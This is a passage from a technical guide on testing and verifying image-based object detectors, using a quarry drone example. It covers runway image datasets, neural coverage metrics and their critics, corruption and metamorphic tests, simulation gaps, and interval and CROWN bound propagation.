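For each runway, a program draws ten random positions and orientations within each of the three distance segments. It then renders these 30 scenes with three satellite-based image sources (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Random draws have the advantage of also covering the values between fixed levels. But because the draws are uniform, they probably include a much larger share of extreme approaches than real traffic does.

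About 980 runways should have given roughly 147,000 images, but the finished set has around 110,000. Bougacha and colleagues discarded scenes where the camera was inside a hillside or the runway markings were too damaged to use. Airports among hills probably lost more images than airports on plains, so testers should recount the images in each condition after cleaning the data.

Coverage of operating conditions depends on which factors are listed. The first version of the LARD dataset included only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A test set could have covered every condition on that version's list without including any images of parallel runways. The new version adds them but still assumes optimal weather, partly because some of the image sources can't render night or bad weather. Good coverage of positions and angles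 therefore doesn't show how a detector performs in fog.

Bougacha and colleagues also labelled runways just outside the ODD, up to twice the permitted limits. A YOLOv8 detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this outer band. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808. But the second detector's average precision on runways inside the ODD was 0.627, against 0.697 for the first, because the score counted its correct detections in the outer band as false alarms. Testers need to decide beforehand how to score an object just outside the limits, such as a truck seen from 121 metres when the drone's limit is 120.

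The image source also affected performance. A YOLOv11 detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Testing only on X-Plane images would not have revealed this weakness. Detectors trained on all five sources had the best average score.

### The missile detector that failed from above

An experimental US Air Force targeting program performed poorly when operating conditions differed from those in training, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, whose late 2021 account is reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first gave the program views of a single surface-to-surface missile, captured by one sensor at an oblique angle. It then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was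 right about 25% of the time, while its own estimate was 90%. He attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

This failure is especially dangerous because the detector's confidence was high, so anyone monitoring only the scores would have missed it. A detector's score reflects patterns in its training images, so it can stay high when the images change.

The evidence is thin, since it consists of a general's remarks, without the number of images or a definition of "right". The case is often cited as a failure caused by the viewing angle, but the sensor and the number of missiles changed as well, so nobody can tell from this comparison which change did the damage. Four tests would have covered every pair of these conditions:

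| Sensor | View | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| old | oblique | one |
| old | from above | several |
| new | oblique | several |
| new | from above | one |

If the angle alone caused the errors, the program would do badly on the two tests from above and well on the two oblique ones. If the sensor caused them, it would do badly on the tests in the last two rows. Separating combinations of causes would take more tests, and pictures of foreign missiles from every angle are hard to get.

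### Coverage inside the network

A list of conditions can omit something important, as the first version of LARD did. This is one reason researchers have looked for coverage measures that don't depend on such a list. These measures are based on the network's units (also called neurons), which are the values a layer computes from the layer before it.

Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Here are the outputs of a layer with four units for three images:

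| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates only one of the four units, unit 1, so coverage is 25%. Image 2 adds unit 2 and brings coverage to 50%. Image 3 adds unit 4 and brings it to 75%. With a threshold of 0, the same three images give 100%, because unit 3 has a positive output for image 3. Results from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same threshold.

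Later measures divide the outputs more finely. Suppose every unit's output stayed between 0 and 1 on the training images. K-multisection coverage splits each unit's range into k equal sections and measures the fraction of all sections that the test images reach. With k = 5, the four units have 20 sections. Unit 1 reaches two of them, unit 2 three, and units 3 and 4 one each, so coverage is 7/20, or 35%. Unit 4's output of 1.3 doesn't count because it lies outside the range.

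Boundary coverage counts only outputs outside the training range. Each unit has one region below its range and one above, so this layer has eight regions. Image 3 reaches one of them, for a coverage of 12.5%. Strong neuron activation coverage, a variant, counts only the upper regions and gives 25%. Full boundary coverage may be impossible because many networks replace negative values with 0, and a unit whose lowest training output was 0 can then never go below it.

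Top-k coverage is the share of units that were among the k strongest in their layer for at least one image. With k = 1, these are units 1, 2 and 4, so coverage is 75%.

### A version of MC/DC for networks

MC/DC requires tests in which one condition by itself changes a decision. Sun and colleagues adapted this to networks by treating each unit as a decision and the units in the previous layer as its conditions. In their sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of condition and decision units if both units change sign between the inputs while every other unit in the condition's layer keeps its sign.

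Their example is a small network with two inputs. For the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the three units in the second layer have these values before the program replaces negative numbers with 0:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Decision unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Unit 1 changes from positive to negative. Units 2 and 3 keep their signs, since the definition counts 0 as positive. The decision unit also changes sign, so the two inputs cover the pair of unit 1 and the decision unit.

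However, unit 1 did not cause the change. The decision unit adds 2 times unit 1, −7 times unit 2 and 1 times unit 3. Unit 1's drop to 0 lowers the sum by only 0.8, to 0, which still counts as positive. The fall to −14 comes entirely from unit 2, which rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign. This can't happen in ordinary MC/DC, because a true-or-false condition has no magnitude that could change while its truth value stays the same. Sign-sign coverage is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC, on which it is modeled.

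Sun and colleagues added further criteria, partly because a decision unit can change sign even when none of its conditions do. Value-sign coverage handles this case by requiring a sufficiently large change in the condition's value instead of a change of sign. All these criteria are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage, but they also create many more pairs to cover, such as a million for two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each.

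### Surprise and spread

Surprise adequacy compares a test image's unit outputs with those from training. In a simplified version, the surprise is the distance to the nearest training image. Suppose that the nearest one for all three images in the four-unit example has the outputs 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. Image 1 differs only in unit 2, so its surprise is 0.1. For image 3 the distance is

√(0² + 0.45² + 0.1² + 1²) = 1.10

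For image 2 it is 0.92. Surprise coverage divides the range of such values into intervals and counts how many contain a value from the test set. With ten intervals between 0 and 2, the values for the three images fall in three different intervals, so coverage is 30%. Published versions estimate how likely the outputs are under the training data, or use more elaborate distances.

Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no threshold or intervals. For one unit, it is the variance of the outputs over all test images. For a layer of m units, it also includes the covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together:

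NLC = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of units i and j

Here cov(i, i) is the variance of unit i. The value for the whole network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues wanted a measure that accounts for the continuous outputs of units and has no settings to choose. In their experiments, their measure outperformed the older ones.

### Do these measures find faults?

Neuron coverage is often too easy to satisfy. Sekhon reports that Sun and colleagues showed 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100%. In Sekhon's experiments on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, two inputs were enough because most inputs activated all its units. The search still found many inputs with suspect results after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage varies between networks, though, and ten random inputs gave an average of only 30.5% across LeNet-1 and two related networks.

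Coverage of a detector's filters is likely to saturate quickly too. A single photograph of the quarry contains edges in all directions, so it may activate most of the early filters, whether or not there is a truck in it, if the tester counts a filter as active when it responds anywhere in the image.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage is meaningful by generating inputs that increase it. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that raising coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even correlate negatively with finding faults. A search for images that activate a neuron that is hard to activate may well produce images that no camera would take.

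In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage is linked to robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from three attack methods, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They then measured each network's coverage on a standard test set and estimated how much an image must change before the network's decision changes. Kendall's correlation coefficient between neuron coverage and this robustness estimate was between −0.16 and −0.29. The coefficient is based on comparing networks in pairs. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is the less robust one in about 65 of every 100 pairs, ignoring ties.

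The result is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks on the same test images, whereas a tester usually has one network and must choose between sets of images. High coverage in their study means that a network's units activate easily, not that someone chose the test set well. Their retraining result is closer to practice. Retraining on adversarial examples did not improve robustness more where those examples raised coverage more.

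Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared seven kinds of coverage with the number of faults that a test set revealed. For each of six combinations of a classifier and a dataset, they drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. Since many errors have the same cause, they grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of that group's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups.

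Of the 210 correlations tested between the seven coverage measures and the number of faults, only 18 were positive and statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about five. Neuron coverage had two such correlations out of 30, k-multisection coverage had five, and one form of surprise coverage had none.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues' explanation is that a network can activate the same units for two images and get only one of them right. Code coverage, by contrast, works because inputs that run the same lines tend to succeed or fail together, so one test can stand for many.

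### Diversity as an alternative

The same study found a better predictor in geometric diversity, which ignores the network under test. A separate, publicly available network turns each image into a list of features such as shapes and colours. If V is the table with one row of features per image, the diversity is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows are at right angles and G is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first, G is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. G is 0 if two images are identical or if there are more images than features, so testers must first remove duplicates and use at least as many features as images.

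Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with the number of faults in all 30 comparisons, but the correlations were modest. Correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 in four of the six combinations they tested, three with handwritten digits or pictures of clothing and one with small colour photographs. In those four, diversity accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in the ranking of test sets. Diversity is a consistent sign of a good test set, but a diverse set can still miss many faults.

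The diversity measure has the practical advantage of needing neither labels nor access to the detector. The drone's testers could record 20,000 frames, calculate their features, and pay annotators to label only the most varied 1,000. The study used small images of single objects, so its results may not apply to a quarry. In a frame of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, the features may describe the ground more than the trucks. Calculating diversity only on the areas around known truck positions would probably help.

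### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage measure. Adding tests should never reduce coverage, because the earlier tests have still been run, but it can reduce NLC. For example, if two images give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any image that doesn't raise the value. The result then depends on the order of the images. If 5 and −5 come first, the value rises from 0 to 25, and 10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the other two images are ignored. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three classifiers on two datasets. The lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same images. They also found that the last layer contributed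 over 89% of the total, so the sum reflects very little of the rest of the network.

NLC has no upper limit either, so a tester can't convert a value of 3.1 into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also questioned the experiment that had favoured NLC. In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets by assumed quality and judged each measure by whether it reproduced the ranking. In one case, they ranked ordinary test images above images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's decisions. When Kim and colleagues tried both kinds on 101 networks with planted faults, the ordinary images exposed 44 of the networks and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show which kind is better, but the result casts doubt on the assumed ranking.

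### What defenders can still claim

Supporters of these measures can fairly reply that a measure may be a good guide for choosing test inputs even if it is a poor rule for deciding when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues suggested that developers search for inputs that raise NLC, not that they treat it as a percentage to complete. Kim and colleagues accept using NLC in this search, apart from the problem with falling values. They also say that Yuan and colleagues properly designed their experiment, which used coverage to guide the generation of test inputs.

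Sekhon's results also seem to support guided search, though they don't isolate the effect of seeking coverage. A search that changed the brightness of digit images to reach new combinations of active units produced 483 suspect inputs out of 550. But the search was also designed to make three networks disagree, and disagreement was taken as the sign of an error. The high rate may come from this second goal, and testing that would require a comparison without the coverage goal. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error, because networks can disagree about an image that the network under test gets right, or all make the same mistake.

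The more persuasive defence is that inactive units can reveal gaps in the test set. Suppose no test image activates unit 3 in the four-unit layer, but several hundred training images do. If the testers look at those training images and find that most show wet sand, the test set probably lacks wet sand, and they have found a gap that their list of conditions missed. This use doesn't require coverage to predict faults, and it gives testers specific images to check. High coverage provides no such information, since two images may be enough to produce it.

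The measures suit different jobs:

| Measure | Reasonable use | Unsuitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of operating conditions | Planning flights and finding missing combinations | Showing recall in any one combination |
| Geometric diversity | Choosing which unlabelled images to label | Estimating recall in operation |
| Neuron, k-multisection and top-k coverage | Finding kinds of training image that the test set lacks; guiding image generators | Deciding that testing is complete |
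| Boundary coverage and surprise | Picking out images unlike the training set for a person to inspect | Predicting how many faults remain |
| Sign-sign and value-sign coverage | Generating pairs of inputs for small networks | Claiming MC/DC for a detector |
| NLC | Guiding image generators, one layer at a time | Setting a pass mark |

The drone's testers could start with the nine flights, add the yellow truck on sand under a high sun, which they have reason to worry about, and use diversity to choose which frames to label. They should set aside a random sample of passes for testing the recall requirement before making any of these choices. If they add difficult images to that sample, its recall will no longer match the drone's recall over the quarry.

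## Testing with altered images: weather, sensor faults and rules that need no labels

The quarry's testers can schedule a flight under a low sun, but not a dust cloud or a failing camera. They can imitate both by altering images they already have. If they darken a labelled image, the truck stays in the same place, so the old label still applies. They can also alter unlabelled images and check that the detector's output changes only as it should.

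### A corruption test, step by step

A corruption is a naturally occurring degradation of an image, such as fog, blur or sensor noise. A corruption test has five steps:

1. List the degradations that the ODD allows and those just beyond its limits.
2. Choose several strengths for each, in physical units where possible.
3. Apply them to the full camera frames, before the program shrinks the frames for the network.
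4. Run the detector with the weights and confidence threshold it will use in flight.
5. Report recall and false alarms separately for each corruption and strength.

Measuring an alteration in physical units lets testers compare its strength with the ODD. Darkness is measured in stops, each of which halves the light. Cameras store brightness on a curved scale, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so losing one stop multiplies every stored value by 0.5^(1/2.2) = 0.73. Losing 2.2 stops halves the stored values, which would take drone images with an average brightness of 120 down to the ODD's lower limit of 60. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) converts the stored values back to light, reduces the light, adds sensor noise and converts back. Multiplying the stored values alone would leave out the noise, which is part of why dark images are difficult.

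Motion blur is measured by the distance the drone moves while the shutter is open. At 10 metres per second with an exposure of 1/100 second, the drone moves 10 centimetres. That distance covers 1 pixel in an image taken from a height of 60 metres and 1.5 pixels from 40 metres.

Fog, smoke and dust follow a standard formula for scattered light:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Artificial fog can be added to an image with the formula I = Jt + A(1 − t), where I is the foggy pixel value, J is the pixel value in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze and t is the share of light that gets through. That share is t = e^(−βd), where β is the density of the haze and d is the distance in metres. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, used artificial fog with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. With β = 0.01, t is 0.55 from 60 metres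 up and 0.30 from 120 metres. If a truck has a value of 0.8 and the gravel around it 0.5, the difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.16 at 60 metres and 0.09 at 120 metres. The same fog is therefore a harder test from higher up, and testers need to know the flying height for each image. The product βd, called the optical depth, combines density and height in one number.

The order of the alterations also matters. In a camera, motion blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the test should apply blur before noise. If the tester adds noise first, a blur that averages four pixels halves the noise. Shrinking the image has the same effect, so noise added to the drone's small image is twice as strong as the same noise added to the camera frame before it is shrunk.

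Here is what the drone's detector might score on 473 test trucks, of which it misses one in the unaltered images:

| Corruption | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light lost | 1 stop: 0.998 | 2.2 stops: 0.987 | 3 stops: 0.704 |
| Motion blur | 1 pixel: 0.998 | 2 pixels: 0.998 | 4 pixels: 0.937 |
| Dust, by optical depth | 0.3: 0.998 | 0.6: 0.894 | 0.9: 0.641 |

A recall of 0.998 means one missed truck, the most allowed in a test of 473 trucks when the required recall is 0.99. The medium strengths for light and blur are the ODD's limits. The detector passes at the blur limit but misses six trucks at the brightness limit, so the engineers must improve it or raise that limit. The dust row shows a gap in the ODD, which sets no limit on dust. The nine conditions produce 4,257 altered images of the same 473 trucks, so the images don't count as 4,257 independent trials. They also cover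 only the chosen strengths, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every strength up to a small bound.

### One score for many corruptions

Michaelis and colleagues introduced a relative score for comparing detectors. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities each, which gives 75 altered copies of a test set. If P(c, s) is the average precision (AP) under corruption c at severity s, then

mPC = the mean of P(c, s) over all 75 copies

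rPC = mPC / P(clean)

In 2019, when test images were altered, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score on the simple images of PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects.

An average across conditions can hide very poor performance in one of them. Suppose a detector has an AP of 60 on clean images, 54 in rain, 51 with blur and 15 in the dark. Its rPC is 40/60, or 67%. A detector that also scores 60 on clean images but 40 under all three conditions has the same rPC, yet may be much safer at dusk. A relative score also hides a poor starting point. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), YOLO11m found only 59% of trucks in clear daytime road scenes. Keeping 90% of that recall in rain would mean finding 53%.

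Newer detectors also lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the AP of three recent YOLO models and RT-DETR, a transformer, fell steadily as severity increased. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested YOLO-World, a detector that also processes language, and its AP approached zero under severe noise and pixelation. The drop looks smaller in *REOBench* (2025), where the score of a detector based on the network SatMAE fell from 62.3 on clean overhead images to an average of 56.8 under 12 corruptions, or 91% of its clean score. The images, corruptions and strengths all differed from those in the Faster R-CNN tests, so this result doesn't show that the SatMAE detector is more robust.

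The results closest to the drone's task come from Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on two sets of drone images of people. They chose each confidence threshold on clean images and kept it for every corruption, as would happen on a real mission. On one set, the strongest rain lowered the detectors' recall by at most 11%. Losing 4.5 stops of light reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both sets, and repeated training runs gave the same result. AP also collapsed, so a lower threshold would not have helped. An operator would have had no warning, because a detector that misses everyone returns the same empty list as one that has correctly searched an empty field.

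A loss of 4.5 stops corresponds to a dim dusk rather than full night. It would lower the average brightness of the drone's images from 120 to about 29, far outside its ODD. The drone therefore needs a way to recognize that it has left its ODD, since the detector's empty output won't indicate this.

### Severity 3 can mean almost anything

Many test tools number their severity levels from 1 to 5. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much these levels change an image. At severity 3, one tool's "Gaussian blur" gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.9 decibels and another's gave 27.4. On a scale of 0 to 255, these correspond to typical pixel errors of about 18 and 11. A detector could appear more robust just because its testers used the second tool.

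A higher severity level doesn't always change the image more, either. One tool's "elastic transform", which warps the image, changed it less at severity 3 than at severity 2. The transform also moves objects without moving their labels, so a correct detection can count as a miss. In another tool, four distortions, including "colour shift" and "quantization", left the images practically unchanged at all five levels by every measure used, so any detector would pass those tests. Testers should therefore measure how much the images have changed before they run the detector.

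This also limits what benchmarks can show. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many detectors at severity 3 of each corruption. Its results can show which detector handles one tool's simulated fog best, but not whether fog is a bigger problem than blur.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled motion blur to the size of the frame, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets were about the same size in pixels, so the blur was far worse for the people in the larger frames. The blur's length in pixels is therefore not enough by itself, and for the drone it should always appear next to the truck's length in pixels.

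Besides weather, Becker and colleagues include damaged focus motors, faulty white balance, memory errors and bad cable connections as sources of image degradation. They found that such faults can cause abrupt failures that ordinary corruption tests don't represent well. To simulate such faults, the drone's testers could blank out a band of rows, repeat an old frame or shift the colours. For some of these faults, the right response is an error message rather than a list of trucks. If half the frame is black, for example, even a perfect detector can't find the trucks in that half.

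### Rules that replace labels

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the correct output for an original input to the correct output for an altered version of it. For example, if a tester doubles every distance on a route planner's map, the shortest route must become exactly twice as long. The tester can check this without knowing the shortest route. Similar rules let testers check a detector on thousands of unlabelled frames, with a person looking only at the frames where the detector's outputs break a rule.

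The simplest relation for the drone is that a mirrored image should give mirrored boxes. The same arithmetic that flips training labels gives the expected coordinates. The test needs a tolerance of a few pixels, because the filters in a trained network are not symmetrical. The relation is wrong if the class depends on left and right, as with "truck indicating left". Flipping can also produce scenes that never occur. If north is always at the top of the drone's images, a left-right flip turns morning shadows into afternoon ones, which is harmless. A top-bottom flip makes noon shadows point south, which doesn't happen at a quarry in Europe, so a failure on that image may not matter.

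If a detector finds a truck in an image, it should still find it after the image is dimmed slightly. This rule doesn't hold when dimming removes the information needed to detect the truck. Suppose a dark truck has a stored value of 6 and the shadow around it has 5. Losing one stop gives 4.4 and 3.7, which both round to 4, so the truck can no longer be distinguished from the shadow. The rule also doesn't apply if the dimmed image falls outside the ODD. Testers may want to review trucks whose scores fall just below the threshold separately from those whose scores drop from 0.9 to nothing.

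Pasting an object into an image should not change the detections far from it. If the tester pastes a digger into the top left corner, the truck at the bottom right should keep its box. The rule does not apply if the digger covers a truck or its shadow, or lands so close that even a person would find the truck harder to recognise. It also does not apply if the detector has a fixed limit on the number of boxes and the digger's box displaces another.

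The relation for video is that a truck should not vanish for one frame and then return. If the camera moves at 10 metres per second and records ten frames per second, the ground shifts by 1 metre between frames, or 10 pixels from a height of 60 metres. The test shifts each box by that amount, adds a margin for the truck's own movement and looks for a matching box in the next frame. It reports every truck that the detector finds, misses and then finds again. The relation does not hold if the truck was briefly hidden, for example by a puff of dust or a conveyor belt above it, or if a frame was dropped or repeated.

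This temporal check is best at finding brief misses, which are the least dangerous. If the planner remembers trucks for a second, a gap of one frame has no effect on the route. Missing a truck throughout a pass is much more dangerous, but the check can't catch this because it only flags objects that disappear from the output. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies all four relations, just as it satisfies the first three NMS properties, so the relations can only supplement a test with labels.

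### What metamorphic tests have found

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They altered road images with blur, brightness changes, rotation, artificial fog, rain and other effects. Their rule was that the steering angle for an altered image should stay close to the human driver's angle for the original:

(driver's angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

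MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The rule uses the driver's angle as a label, but one label works for any number of altered copies.

With λ = 5, the tests reported 6,339 errors, of which Tian and colleagues judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. Among the 330 errors from simple changes such as rotation and blur, they judged 27 (8%) to be false alarms. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and they were checking their own tool.

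The total is a poor measure of how many faults the networks had, because 4,112 of the reports come from one network's results in fog and may share a single cause. The total also depends heavily on the tolerance. For the simple changes, the number of reported errors fell from 23,391 with λ = 1 to 330 with λ = 5 and three with λ = 10. Testers should therefore set the tolerance from a requirement before they run the test. For the drone, this could be the 3 metres of position error that the planner can handle.

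Tian and colleagues also had to deal with alterations that change the correct steering angle, such as a 30-degree rotation, which makes the road point in another direction. They kept only the simple changes for which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This filter reduces false alarms, but it can also discard real failures. If a network steered badly in almost every darkened image, its average error would be high and the filter would remove those images from the results.

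Wang and Su (2020), in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, tested detectors rather than steering networks. Their tool, MetaOD, cuts objects out of some pictures and inserts them into others. It then compares the detections before and after, ignoring the inserted object, and counts any other difference as an error. This rule needs no labels and is the same one used in the drone example with the pasted digger.

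Among later tools, that of Wang, Yang and Shao (2021) removes an object instead of adding one, and *ObjTest* inserts, removes or replaces objects to test YOLOv5. Removing an object avoids covering a neighbouring one, but the program has to generate the background that was behind it, and a badly filled patch can itself confuse the detector.

*Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* argues more generally that if an image with a pasted object looks unreal to a person, a detector's failure on it may not reflect how well the detector works. That project therefore builds three-dimensional models of vehicles from real photos and inserts them with the right perspective. For the drone, a pasted digger should at least be the right size for the flying height and have a shadow that matches the others in the image.

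### Simulated and generated images

A simulator creates the whole scene, so testers can choose the weather, the height and the position of every truck, and they get exact labels automatically. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, described driving scenes with 32 attributes, such as road type, speed and weather. Their real test recordings contained only sunny weather, while the simulator could also produce rain and snow. They concluded that simulated images could replace real ones when testing their steering networks. That may not apply to the drone, because a steering network can rely on large shapes such as road edges. A truck 20 pixels long gives a detector little except fine detail, which is the hardest thing to simulate accurately.

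Testers can measure the gap by rebuilding real scenes in the simulator, with the same height, sun and truck positions, and comparing the results truck by truck. Suppose they do this for 500 trucks in difficult conditions:

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the real image | 470 | 12 |
| Missed in the real image | 6 | 12 |

Recall is similar on the real images (0.964) and the simulated ones (0.952), but the detector often misses different trucks in each. Half of the 24 simulated misses don't occur in the real images, and a third of the 18 real misses don't occur in simulation. The simulator can suggest where the detector might fail, but testers must confirm each suspected weakness with real photographs. Otherwise, engineers may spend weeks correcting a problem that exists only in the simulation, such as unrealistic gravel. Testers must also confirm passes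 in simulation, because the detector missed six trucks only in the real images.

An image generator that repaints a summer photo as a winter one may also redraw or remove a truck in the scene, so someone has to check that the original label is still correct.

In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's low-light tests, artificially darkened images correctly revealed a weakness but were a poor guide to whether further training had fixed it. To check the collapse they saw in simulated dusk, they ran the detectors on 300 real night images from drones, and the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Real night is darker than the simulated dusk, so this result supports the finding but doesn't confirm it exactly. They then trained the detectors further on artificially darkened images. Recall at the strongest artificial darkness, which they had kept out of this training, rose by 0.06 to 0.19, but the improvement did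 not carry over to the real night images.

### Robustness to one corruption may not carry over

Two corruptions can look alike to a person but affect a detector very differently. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's artificial smoke and dust, at their strongest settings, reduced image contrast to nearly the same level, but YOLOv11's recall was 0.391 in the smoke and only 0.058 in the dust. The dust was brown instead of grey and included coarse grains, but the experiment doesn't show which difference lowered recall. Becker and colleagues similarly warn that a detector that works well with Gaussian blur may fail with motion blur or a badly focused lens. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, detectors trained on COCO performed well with brightness changes and mild blur but less well with noise and strong blur.

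Training a detector on images with a particular corruption usually improves its performance on that corruption. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that adding foggy images to the training set raised average precision in fog and made it vary less between light and dense fog. But when Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained detectors on darkened images, the detectors lost some performance under other conditions, and how much they lost depended on the type of detector.

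Michaelis and colleagues improved performance across corruption types by repainting training images in the style of random paintings, which changes textures but keeps shapes. They also report that detectors that did better on their artificial corruptions were more robust in natural conditions such as rain and snow. Their rules forbid training on any of the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector handles degradations it has not seen. None of this covers patterns designed to fool a detector.

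If the drone's engineers add artificial dust to the training images, a better score on artificial dust is weak evidence that the detector works better in real dust. They need to test it on photographs of trucks in real dust that were kept out of training, and repeat the darkness and blur tests with the new weights.

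## Proving that small image changes cannot alter a detection

A corruption test covers only the altered images that the tester produces. A detector may find a truck in ten noisy copies of an image and miss it in the eleventh. If the changes are small enough, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that the detector will not fail on any altered copy, without running the detector on each one.

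### What the proof establishes

The property to prove is called local robustness. It concerns one image x₀, a set of allowed changes to that image and a limit t. A detected box is locally robust if

IoU(box for x, ground truth) ≥ t for every image x in the allowed set

The most common set contains every image whose colour values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues apply the definition to the box with the highest confidence and assume that the change leaves the real object where it was. That assumption is reasonable for changes in noise and brightness, but not for a moving camera.

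A verifier can prove the property, find an image that violates it (a counterexample), or give up because time has run out or its estimates are too rough. Giving up doesn't mean the detector is faulty. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, PyRAT, whose developers claim it is sound and complete for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

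A proof is easy for a detector with a single layer, like the simplified one whose score for a truck fell from 0.77 to 0.23 when each of 2,400 colour values shifted by 0.01 in the worst direction. If no value changes by more than 0.0095, the same calculation gives a lowest possible score of 0.253. This is above the drone's threshold of 0.25, so no image within that limit can make the detector miss the truck. A change of 0.0095 is a little over two of the 255 steps between black and white, so each value can take up to five levels, and the proof covers up to 5²⁴⁰⁰ images, a number with 1,678 digits.

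### Following intervals through the layers

A real detector has many layers with a nonlinear function between them. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method for such networks, replaces every number in the calculation with the range of values it could take. The program starts with a range for each pixel and applies rules such as these:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
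- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

The range computed by interval arithmetic always contains the true range, and the calculation takes little longer than running the network. But the computed range can be too wide, because the method does not track how the values depend on one another. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the distance of x from 0, so its true range for x between −1 and 1 is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 1 for each term, and so 0 to 2 for the sum. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

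This error grows from layer to layer because each layer combines thousands of values that depend on the same pixels. When Cohen and colleagues used interval arithmetic for all the layers of their networks, they could not prove any box stable, even for the smallest image changes they reported.

### Straight lines and separate cases

The CROWN method keeps track of the dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these two lines cancels x and leaves 1. The lower line is 0 for both terms, so CROWN finds the true range for the sum, 0 to 1.

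For a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its lines, until the lower and upper bounds on the output are weighted sums of the pixel values. The worst case of a weighted sum is easy to calculate, as in the detector with one layer.

Straight lines are not always tight enough. Suppose the shift of a box's left edge, in pixels, is

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

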